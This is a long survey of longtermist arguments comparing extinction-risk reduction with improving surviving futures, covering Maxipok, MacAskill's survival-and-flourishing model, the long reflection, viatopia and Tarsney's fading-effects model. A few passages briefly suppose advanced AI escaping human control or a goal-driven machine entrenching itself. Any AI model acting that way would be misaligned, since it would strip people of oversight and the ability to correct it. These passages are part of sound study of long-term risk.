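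Bostrom's main reply was that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more that "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If futures vary continuously in value, we need "a more complicated calculation". He thought that extinction fits the two-way division well, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. But he granted that differences in global values and coordination might change long-run value by degrees.

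The case for preventing catastrophe first depends heavily on how much the value of futures without one varies. Suppose we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and every future without one is worth at least 0.95 whatever we do, on a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for the best possible future. Improving those futures could then add at most 0.04 to expected value, while eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe would add at least 0.19. If the value of those futures varies widely, improving them could add much more.

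I think Beckstead is right that *Astronomical Waste* cannot by itself establish Maxipok. Bostrom replies that Maxipok is a useful simplification, and whether it is depends on how widely good futures differ in value.

### Two practical defences

The dispute resumed in January 2026, when MacAskill and Assadi argued in *Against Maxipok* that people could improve the values and institutions that may become permanent this century without preventing any existential catastrophe. They make the case at greater length in *Beyond Existential Risk*, using the strong world government as an example in which following Maxipok means choosing the worse option.

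In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to asking whether Maxipok is "false". A heuristic is a rough guide that will sometimes give the wrong answer, so he thinks we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics that the same people might reasonably adopt.

He thinks the longer paper attacks a much stronger claim, that whenever the long-term stakes are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. In an illustration from *Beyond Existential Risk*, an action achieving 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit would have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing risk. Showing that better actions exist is enough to refute this claim. But someone deciding whether to give up Maxipok also needs practical guidance for finding those actions,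 and some reason to expect that following it will lead to better results.

Cotton-Barratt also suggests that Maxipok could work under a weaker condition than a strict two-way division of futures. Perhaps most lock-ins that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not. He also does not want everyone to adopt Maxipok, and has argued elsewhere that other heuristics may be more effective even if futures do divide roughly in two.

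This defence is reasonable, but it does not show that Maxipok is the better rule. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a rival rule of avoiding harmful lock-ins and improving any that do occur, and neither side has shown which rule leads to better decisions. Maxipok requires fewer estimates, since its users need not judge how much a constitution or a change in values would improve every later century. That advantage disappears when we already have good estimates, as in the world government example, because we can then do the calculation without a heuristic.

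Another participant in the 2026 debate defended Maxipok on political grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. For example, rival governments could all support a ban on weapons that could destroy life on Earth while disagreeing completely about what to do with other galaxies. Moving away from Maxipok could therefore push people towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps that let one party settle the outcome for everyone.

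However, broad support for preventing extinction is not always a reason to put more effort into it. A participant in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, suggested that a wider coalition would make extinction risk easier to reduce but leave work on values more neglected. If few people are working on values, an extra person may achieve more there.

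The political defence also supports only part of Maxipok. Rival powers can agree that extinction is bad, but permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, and a government may see its own permanent rule as a success. Rival powers might still agree to prevent any one of them from gaining permanent control, since each has reason to fear that another would gain it first.

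## The case for improving the futures in which humanity survives

Beckstead argued that making surviving futures better could rival preventing catastrophe, but he didn't estimate how much room for improvement there is. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, does so with a model that has two factors. Let *S* be the probability that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. Let *F* be the expected value of the future if it does, on the scale where extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, so the expected value of the future is roughly

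$$S \times F.$$

MacAskill calls the two factors "Surviving" (*S*) and "Flourishing" (*F*). He illustrates the model with *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which are close to his own estimates and give the future an expected value of 0.08. If humanity were certain to survive, the expected value would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If instead every surviving future were as good as a best feasible one, it would rise to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk of catastrophe.

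These figures compare the room for improvement in each factor. They don't measure what a year's work or a million dollars could achieve, and both inputs are judgements that nobody can check against data.

### How much depends on the inputs

Full flourishing would add *S*(1 − *F*) to expected value, and certain survival would add (1 − *S*)*F*. The first gain is larger whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The first four rows below use values from the essays, and the last is an invented case of someone pessimistic about survival but hopeful about what follows.

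| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that announced the series, MacAskill concedes that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. But even someone who puts the risk at 50% and accepts an *F* of 10% would find nine times as much room for improvement in Flourishing as in survival. MacAskill cites much lower estimates, including 4% for extinction this century from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong records. One commenter objected that people who have thought longest about controlling advanced AI give far higher figures.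 Another replied that worried people are more likely to take up the subject.

*F* is harder to estimate. If it were 90%, with *S* still at 80%, certain survival would add 0.18 and full flourishing only 0.08. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think *F* is low because a near-best future may be a narrow target that later people will miss. Even so, Moorhouse points out in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) that a society could achieve a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be far better than today's world.

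Surviving this century also doesn't guarantee a long future, as several commenters on the announcement noted. MacAskill replied that danger in later centuries reduces the value of work on *S* and on *F* equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This holds if neither kind of work changes the later danger. But the chance of surviving later centuries is then a third factor that people might try to improve. If it were 50%, the future in MacAskill's illustration would be worth 0.04. Making later survival certain would raise this to 0.08, while making survival certain this century would raise it only to 0.05. MacAskill suspects that the ways to reduce later risk, such as wiser decision-making, look more like work on Flourishing. One commenter countered that independent settlements on other planets would reduce later risk without making anyone wiser.

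The ratio also depends on where we draw the line between survival and flourishing. In a supplement, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell count humanity as failing to survive only if something has made it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent tyranny worth 1% of a best feasible future therefore counts as survival with very little flourishing, though Bostrom would probably call it an existential catastrophe.

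In an invented example, *S* stays at 80%, nine in ten surviving futures are tyrannies worth 0.01, and the rest are worth 0.91, so *F* is 10%. If the tyrannies count as catastrophes, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 8%, and the average value of the futures that avoid it rises to 0.91. Preventing every catastrophe would then add 0.83, while perfecting the remaining futures would add less than 0.01. This reverses the ranking without changing the futures or their probabilities. MacAskill's 36 is a good reason to look beyond extinction and other near-total losses, but it counts against Maxipok only if much of the missing value lies in futures too good to call catastrophes.

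### Acts that change both factors

Many acts change both the chance of catastrophe and the value of the futures without one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates the two effects. It compares an act *x* with a baseline *b*, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. These play the same roles as *S* and *F*. With catastrophe at 0, the act changes expected value by *P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub>. Subtracting and adding *P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub>, then regrouping, gives

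$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the act's "existential impact", the part that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its "trajectory impact", the part that comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs.

The two terms have opposite signs in the paper's world government case, where a strong government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make every later time 5% less valuable. With *K*<sub>b</sub> set at 1, the rise in *P* from 0.99 to 1 gives an existential impact of +0.01, and the fall in *K* from 1 to 0.95 gives a trajectory impact of −0.05. Together they lower expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Only the first term matters under Maxipok, so it favours the government.

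The answer would be the same if *K*<sub>b</sub> were 0.1, because the government reduces whatever value there would otherwise be by 5%. It would change if the government removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, or if the government were unlikely to last. Suppose the government has some chance of becoming permanent, and otherwise dissolves without lasting harm once the danger has passed. The expected loss is then 0.05 multiplied by that chance, which is less than the gain of 0.01 if the chance is below 20%. So the case counts against Maxipok only if lock-in is a serious possibility. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to bring lock-in, or some similarly persistent effect, as extinction.

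In this example the more dangerous world is also the better one. MacAskill and Trammell usually expect the opposite, because a world on the brink of catastrophe is probably doing badly in other ways. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average *F* is 10%, as in the main illustration. But 95% of the risk comes from the badly run world. Preventing a catastrophe would therefore save a future worth only 1.9% on average, so work on survival would be about a fifth as valuable as the averages suggest. Removing the entire risk would add 0.0038 to expected value, rather than 0.02.

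The correlation could also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell mention that if better algorithms could get far more out of existing computers, AI might be more likely to escape human control, but a good future could also contain more value. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected more broadly that competition between scientists, companies and countries has produced much of humanity's progress but also drives the risk from AI. A single global power might be safer but lead to a worse future, as in the world government case. MacAskill replied that the benefits of competition may not carry over to a world with very advanced AI, but admitted to feeling torn about centralised power. The two-world example deserves little weight until there is better evidence about the direction of the correlation.

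### Changing when lock-in happens, or what it contains

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways to improve the future other than by preventing a catastrophe. People can change when a lock-in happens or what becomes permanent.

Clauses that force later generations to reauthorise a space treaty are an example of the first. Governments could write similar clauses into laws on the rights of digital beings (minds that run on computers). They could also agree to limit the computing power available for AI, to delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and give humanity longer to deliberate. Delay improves the future in this way only if people use the time to choose better. Sometimes it may be better to hurry a decision, for instance if worse leaders are likely to take office before it is due.

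Reformers could try to change what becomes permanent by spreading power across the institutions that will govern artificial general intelligence, so that no single country or company dominates them. They could also try to put humble and morally serious people in charge of designing those institutions, and keep out ideologues and would-be dictators. A third option is to try to increase the share of other star systems that goes to groups with better values. If the first division of space lasts, even a small increase in that share would make the future slightly better for as long as civilisation exists, whether or not it prevents any catastrophe.

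Changing the timing is closer to preserving options, and changing the content is closer to optimising. But most of these proposals concern who will make the permanent decisions and how, and few specify an ideal society. MacAskill thinks committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", his word for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

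A commenter in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future if humanity will probably miss it. *No Easy Eutopia* compares such a future to a small island that an expedition is trying to reach. The commenter would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably drifts towards better futures. MacAskill's model can accommodate this. In it, moving from a future worth 0% to one worth 10% counts for exactly as much as moving from 50% to 60%, so an improvement can be worth making even if humanity never reaches a near-best future. The two approaches would conflict if improving society led it permanently into a merely good future, and somebody would then have to estimate how much better a near-best future would be.

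MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", which are events where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They suggest the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place when artificial general intelligence arrives. On MacAskill's illustrative numbers, a decision would reach this threshold if it raised *S* from 80% to 80.08%, or *F* from 10% to 10.01%. The choice about the world government changes expected value by about 4%, forty times the threshold.

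Existential risks can be grand challenges too. Removing the 1% risk of bioterrorism without reducing later value would change expected value by about 1%. MacAskill and Assadi say their argument does not make such work less valuable in absolute terms. However, the threshold measures how much depends on a decision, and an event can pass it even if only a few governments can influence the result.

### Whether extra effort would help

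*Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) was an online event that asked whether reducing extinction risk was a better use of extra effort than improving the futures in which humanity survives. David Manheim titled his contribution "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?" MacAskill considers tractability the weakest point in his own case, so he claims only that the two kinds of work matter about equally, not that Flourishing should come first.

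He and Trammell compare Flourishing and Surviving using three quantities. Scale is the value of solving a given share of a problem, tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar or worker provides. They guess that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times more neglected and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, and they think the last two differences roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these guesses would put Flourishing ahead by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Their conclusion is much more modest, as it should be, because the product of three rough guesses is less certain than any one of them.

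MacAskill and Trammell's argument about neglect starts from self-interest. The US government values preventing one expected death at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend this much, but they think clear warnings could lead people to act on some of this hidden demand. Few people care in the same way about how their distant descendants use other star systems.

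But the two admit that the same indifference makes people harder to persuade. Some may resist, for example if giving legal rights to AI systems would disadvantage people alive today. Rules for space or digital minds also usually require agreement among many parties, whereas a single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or build bunkers. Some of these problems will arise only after AI is very advanced, so work on them now could prove irrelevant or eventually have no effect.

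On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability varies less between problems than scale and neglectedness do. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, a doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. They think that few problems with any visible plan of attack are much worse than that. They give more weight to the history of work on AI risk. People who wanted to work on it or donate to it once had almost nowhere to go, but research and new organisations changed this within about a decade. The example is encouraging, but it is a single field, picked because it grew. Its growth also shows that it can absorb money and talent, but doesn't show how far it has reduced the danger.

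Even a well-funded effort might make things worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, which finds much of the series persuasive, objects that nobody knows what society will look like after artificial general intelligence. A space treaty signed now might block a better one that advanced AI would have helped write. Protecting democracies might be less valuable if they then rushed to settle space.

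The argument from doublings doesn't meet this objection, because it assumes that more resources bring progress. If a policy is equally likely to raise or lower *F* by one percentage point, it has no expected trajectory impact, however much room for improvement there is. But modest foresight would make a large difference. On MacAskill's numbers, a policy with a 60% chance of raising *F* by one point and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount would add 0.0016 to expected value, as much as cutting existential risk by 1.6 percentage points. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people can do noticeably better than chance when they try to shape institutions that may last for millions of years.

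Work on survival faces a similar doubt. MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive, and if it were negative, raising *S* would do harm. A commenter on the announcement concluded that promoting flourishing is more reliably good, since a higher *F* is better whatever its starting value. A higher *F* is indeed better, but no particular policy is certain to raise it. Giving digital beings rights might protect them from abuse, but it might also leave humans outnumbered and without power. MacAskill accepted both points.

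Cotton-Barratt wanted more practical guidance than *Beyond Existential Risk* gives. MacAskill and Trammell had already suggested that one way to begin is to work on small, present-day versions of the larger problems. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for other star systems. Campaigners would find out within years whether they could influence the mining rules, but it would take much longer to learn whether those rules affected how humanity divides up other star systems.

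## The case for first building a society that can choose well

Campaigners who want better rules for dividing up other star systems need some idea of what those rules should lead to. They could aim for an ideal society, or only for humanity to survive the century. Some longtermists prefer an intermediate aim, which is to build a society that is likely to make good choices and let it decide where to go next.

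### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have promoted one version of this idea, the long reflection. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. They would start once they had reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero and finish before settling other stars. He has also suggested a period of a million years.

MacAskill's main reason is humanity's record of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending the idea, adds that if people had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

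A long wait would lose humanity little of the reachable universe. At the rate Ord calculated, a delay of 10,000 years would put about one part in 500,000 of it out of reach, and a delay of a million years about one part in 5,000. Danger during the wait matters far more. If each century carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. To keep the total risk over that period below 1%, humanity would have to cut the risk to about one in 10,000 per century, which is why Ord puts existential security first.

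Ord's version is more modest than MacAskill's early one. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that humanity should spend centuries or more on reflection before making major irreversible changes. He compares this to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for centuries while ordinary life went on. People could act without a complete theory of value, as long as they were confident enough in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be permanent.

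### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt offers a reason to think that people alive today could affect whether humanity ever reaches such a state. He supposes, for illustration, that a great future requires getting twenty independent decisions right. If humanity had a 50% chance of getting each one right, it would get all twenty right about one time in a million. With a 99% chance, it would do so 82% of the time. Great futures are therefore likely only if humanity has a reliably good way of making decisions.

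Aiming directly at a great future is hard because we cannot see far enough ahead. Cotton-Barratt describes two limits. People can prepare for specific events only up to the "planning horizon", which is usually less than twenty years away, though they can still pursue broader aims beyond it. Past the "foresight horizon", they usually cannot predict the effects of their actions at all. He thinks this second horizon is at most about a thousand years away, and perhaps much closer if technological change speeds up.

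Stable states are the exception, because if humanity is extinct in 500 years, we can be confident it will still be extinct in a million. An act that changes the chance of extinction before the foresight horizon therefore has a predictable effect long after it. Cotton-Barratt understands Maxipok as resting on this reasoning. If our other effects become unpredictable, we can at least try to keep humanity out of the permanent bad states.

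He suggests that there may also be a good stable state, which he calls "good reflective governance". A society in this state has good enough judgement, and a good enough starting point, to eventually reach something great. It would understand that its successors also needed good judgement, so it would try to leave them institutions at least as good as its own, and to avoid extinction and other traps. Longtermists would then have two targets before the foresight horizon: avoiding catastrophe and reaching good reflective governance.

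A society may want to protect its judgement but be unable to, since a stronger power might conquer it. The same wish could also make bad governments permanent. Cotton-Barratt mentions a dictatorship that reflects carefully but misses what is valuable, and a thoughtful machine with a worthless goal. Each would have as much reason as a good society to protect its way of making decisions.

For this reason he warns against trying to set up good reflective governance within the planning horizon. Nobody yet knows what it requires, and founders who left out an essential value or habit of thought might create a permanent society that never noticed the gap. He worries less about including too much, because good reflection can discard what it doesn't need, although a few ingredients might corrupt the process from within. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that people are bad at philosophy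 and long-term strategy and overestimate their own competence, so more thinking could be enough only after they corrected these flaws.

In the meantime, Cotton-Barratt favours encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action, and studying what good reflective governance would involve. He doubts that most other long-lasting changes should be high priorities, because a stable state of any other kind may stop people from reconsidering. He differs from MacAskill and Assadi, who would also try to improve what becomes permanent. His caution could be a mistake if less careful people are about to found permanent institutions, because a flawed attempt at good ones may then be better than none.

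### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of viatopia, of which the long reflection is one proposed form. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares viatopia to a waystation on a journey whose destination nobody knows yet. Similarly, teenagers who don't know what career they want can still know that a good education will keep their options open.

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of the essay with fuller notes, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On MacAskill's illustrative figures for survival and flourishing, our present prospects are worth 0.08 of that best future, so entering a viatopia would make them at least six times better. An "outcome" here includes a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a future is spoiled if a dictator seized power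 to create it can deny that it is near-best, however kindly the dictator ruled.

The exact definition measures how good a society's prospects are and does not require the society to be open or safe. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on a bounded view, so it would qualify even if its people had made it impossible to change. A society with a 55% chance of a best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would also qualify. Openness and safety matter to MacAskill because he expects them to lead to better futures, and he could be wrong about that.

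MacAskill contrasts his approach with two others. Utopians work out an ideal society and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad even apart from the atrocities committed in the name of utopia, since many ideal societies, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, now look dreadful. The philosopher Karl Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". Its supporters fix the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall picture of where society should go. Like a walker in fog who always steps uphill, they may end up on a small hill instead of the highest one.

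MacAskill objects that piecemeal engineering does not help people choose between urgent problems. He is writing about the transition to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Governments may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and cooperation. People who look only for the next improvement may take the quick gain and damage humanity's later prospects.

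One reader asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions, given that piecemeal reformers also want wealth, knowledge and safety. The world government from *Beyond Existential Risk* may be one such case. It would solve the urgent problem of bioterrorism, so a piecemeal reformer might support it, while someone aiming for viatopia would object that it could permanently reduce moral diversity. But a sensible piecemeal reformer would also worry about creating a government that nobody could remove. In practice the two approaches differ mainly in how much weight they give to distant consequences.

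### Can a society keep its options open without closing any?

The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill adapts the term to "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His provisional list has five of these and five conditions that would help a society steer well. Every item could also close off some options, as the examples in the last column illustrate.

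| Proposed condition | Type | How it could close options |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Primary good | People may use up resources that their descendants would have used better |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Primary good | Nobody can uninvent a weapon or a method of surveillance |
| Coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition | Primary good | Powers strong enough to stop wars may also be able to stop dissent |
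| Gains from trade | Primary good | Owners may permanently sell rights that later generations would want |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Primary good | Preventing every attack may require constant surveillance |
| A wide variety of possible futures | Steering | Society must forbid some acts, such as seizing other star systems |
| Ability and motivation to reflect on values | Steering | Schools may teach one style of reasoning and neglect others |
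| Deliberation in which better arguments win over time | Steering | Someone has to set the rules of debate |
| Decisions that help people realise their values | Steering | People may choose to make their present values permanent |
| Structures that nobody can easily overturn | Steering | Flaws in the structures become hard to remove |

The conflict between variety and stability is the hardest to avoid. Ord suggests that humanity should try to minimise lock-in, but he notes that some options, such as deliberately causing our own extinction, would destroy most of the others. Keeping the widest range of futures open therefore means making such acts harder. Ord would rather delay them, or require a large supermajority, than ban them for ever, because there is a small chance we will discover that extinction would be for the best. For the option to stay open, that supermajority has to be achievable.

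Protecting an open society therefore requires locking something in, at least softly. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, MacAskill compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention. He would lock in a way of deliberating that allows experiments, and leave the outcome open. But the rules for making decisions influence which decisions people make. Requiring unanimity favours the existing arrangement, and giving each mind one vote could hand control to digital beings that can copy themselves.

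Some people would also object to the values an open society makes permanent. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, quotes this passage and criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. For instance, a religious community that regards its deepest values as settled may see a permanent commitment to exploration as a victory for somebody else's values.

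A reader of MacAskill's essay suggested going further, with viatopia "all the way down", so that society never gives a final answer about how to live. This would avoid a mistaken final choice, but never committing can also close off options. A society that kept putting off settling other galaxies would eventually lose the chance to reach nearly all of them.

### Objections to a planned period of reflection

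In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change is too common for anyone to suspend it. Within a few decades, many people's small choices in the same direction add up to broad changes that society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this would amount to a world government. People would also grow used to a static society devoted to debate. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, small groups could keep blocking the decision, and the reflection might last for ever.

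Ord's version avoids part of this objection, since he would stop only acts that might be major permanent mistakes. Another defender proposed allowing changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they can be reversed in principle. But if difficulty doesn't count, it is unclear whether anything except total extinction is irreversible. The organisers of a reflection would therefore have to decide how hard a change must be to undo before they forbid it. A low threshold would require the government that Hanson fears, and a high one would allow many of the changes that people wanted time to consider.

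Hanson accepts that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and a fifty-year ban on claims to other star systems could be an example. His argument is much stronger against a society-wide pause than against a limited ban like this.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could begin a long reflection without first making the choices it hoped to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and preparing for the debate might involve enhancing human intelligence, but the reflection was meant to examine both decisions. Sustaining the pause would also be difficult. A 10,000-year reflection would span about 500 generations, and many people would have to give up benefits for distant descendants. Whoever broke the pause first might gain a galaxy, and people would have less reason to wait the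 more they expected someone else to break it. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking the pause.

A shorter reflection would ease these pressures. MacAskill now says that viatopia need not last long in calendar time, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people might make more progress in a few years with AI's help than in 1,000 years without it.

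Stocker anticipated this reply. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform a million times as many operations each second as all human brains in history. But people would still have to build the computer, and might make irreversible mistakes on the way. He also doubts that philosophy is mainly a matter of computation, since great works often owe their strengths to their writers' circumstances. Letting people keep the final say would also limit the speed of reflection, because people take time to change their minds. MacAskill has said it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them offer arguments and let humans judge.

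*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that a pause could make people worse at thinking. It considers a harsh version that restricts both economic growth and space settlement, and grants that the idea's supporters may not have meant this. Businesses lose money and armies lose wars when they misunderstand the world. Without such penalties, beliefs might spread because they are fun to hold or because believers punish doubters. In an economy that had stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to win resources rather than to find the truth.

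MacAskill offers a partial answer in *What We Owe the Future*, where he recommends a diversity of cultures and fairly free migration, so that people's moves would give some evidence about which societies are better. According to the essay, this evidence can mislead. A slightly happier society that raised no children could attract migrants from a neighbour that raised many. It would then look better, even though it could not survive without that neighbour. MacAskill also considers limiting each country's population to stop any one culture from dominating. Such limits could close the most attractive countries to migrants, and migration would then give much less evidence about which societies are better.

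The evidence that a pause would damage people's reasoning is thin. The essay relies on examples such as Japan's long period of isolation and a contrast between universities and businesses. Ord also expects progress in most areas to continue during the reflection. In a 2020 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, titled *The Precipice*, he advised longtermists against trying to slow technology, because this would be extremely difficult and would alienate the people they need to persuade. Still, a ban on leaving the solar system would eventually limit growth, even if unintentionally. The essay proposes that humanity reflect while it expands. But if the first settlers can defend their star systems indefinitely, they may be free to ignore whatever those reflecting on Earth discover.

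Other critics ask who would have the right to organise any of this. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of acting as humanity's legislators without authority or consent. A reader of his viatopia essay objected similarly to the word "we", and thought that expecting a useful consensus was itself utopian. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* says that a small group will probably have to act to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that a committee would probably not do well. It argues that the group must still avoid making anyone's present moral opinions permanent.

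MacAskill agrees that no single ruler should decide. He told Wiblin that the people who win total power are often terrible, and that rulers whom nobody challenges are less likely to reflect well on their values. If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to one country, because even five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would is only about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one would is 83%. The coalition would therefore be much safer only if its other members could restrain any that became authoritarian. MacAskill admits a "huge tension" between such a project and his wish to spread power widely.

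In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would start from the markets and democracies we already have. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", because both sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. Markets gather information and encourage innovation, while democracies correct errors and let people with different values live together. In an interview with Forethought, Goldstein and Salib recommend improving these institutions at the margin instead of designing a detailed end state.

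But viatopia is meant to be temporary, and some versions are thoroughly liberal. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust existing institutions with permanent decisions. MacAskill sees little reason to think that markets and rivalry between states will produce anything close to the best outcome. Goldstein and Salib think that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy will survive advanced AI, but they accept that AI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need human supporters. Democracy can also correct errors only if voters get another chance, and they may not get one once settlers have left for another galaxy.

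## The case for letting near-term effects decide

Plans to prevent extinction, improve permanent institutions or prepare for a long reflection all assume that people alive today can foreseeably improve the far future, and most also assume that they ought to try. A philanthropist who doubts either assumption can still care about future people, but might reasonably spend $1 million on whatever does the most good over the next few decades, such as vitamin supplements for children in poor countries.

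### Effects that fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe. He starts from evidence that forecasts get worse the further ahead people look. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts made more than a century ahead.

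Most longtermist projects try to move the world into a better state that will last. Tarsney points out that the worse state would also have had to last. A reform does little for the far future if later people soon undo it, or if somebody else would soon have achieved it. He models both possibilities as "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the project succeeded. If the project prevented human extinction, a later extinction would nullify it, and so would the rise of another intelligent species that would have taken our place.

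If these events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The project's expected value is then

$$p\int_0^{t_f}\left[v_e + v_s\,n\big(s(t-t_l)\big)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt.$$

Here *t* = 0 is a thousand years from now, and *p* is how much the project raises the probability that civilisation still exists then. Civilisation on Earth produces value *v*<sub>e</sub> a year, and each settled star adds *v*<sub>s</sub>. Settlement begins at time *t*<sub>l</sub> and spreads at speed *s*. The number of stars within a given distance of Earth is *n*, and the last stars burn out at time *t*<sub>f</sub>.

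Tarsney mostly chooses values unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by *p* = 2 × 10^-14. He also assumes that settlers would travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star would support 300 million people. The alternative is to spend the same money on public health, which would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life.

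| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Value of preventing catastrophe if humanity settles space (health spending = 1) | Value if it never leaves the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, preventing catastrophe is the better use of the money when *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about one event every 7,400 years. The project's value rises steeply as *r* falls because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The integral of *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> over all future time is 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>, so a rate ten times lower makes the project about 10,000 times more valuable while settlers remain within our galaxy.

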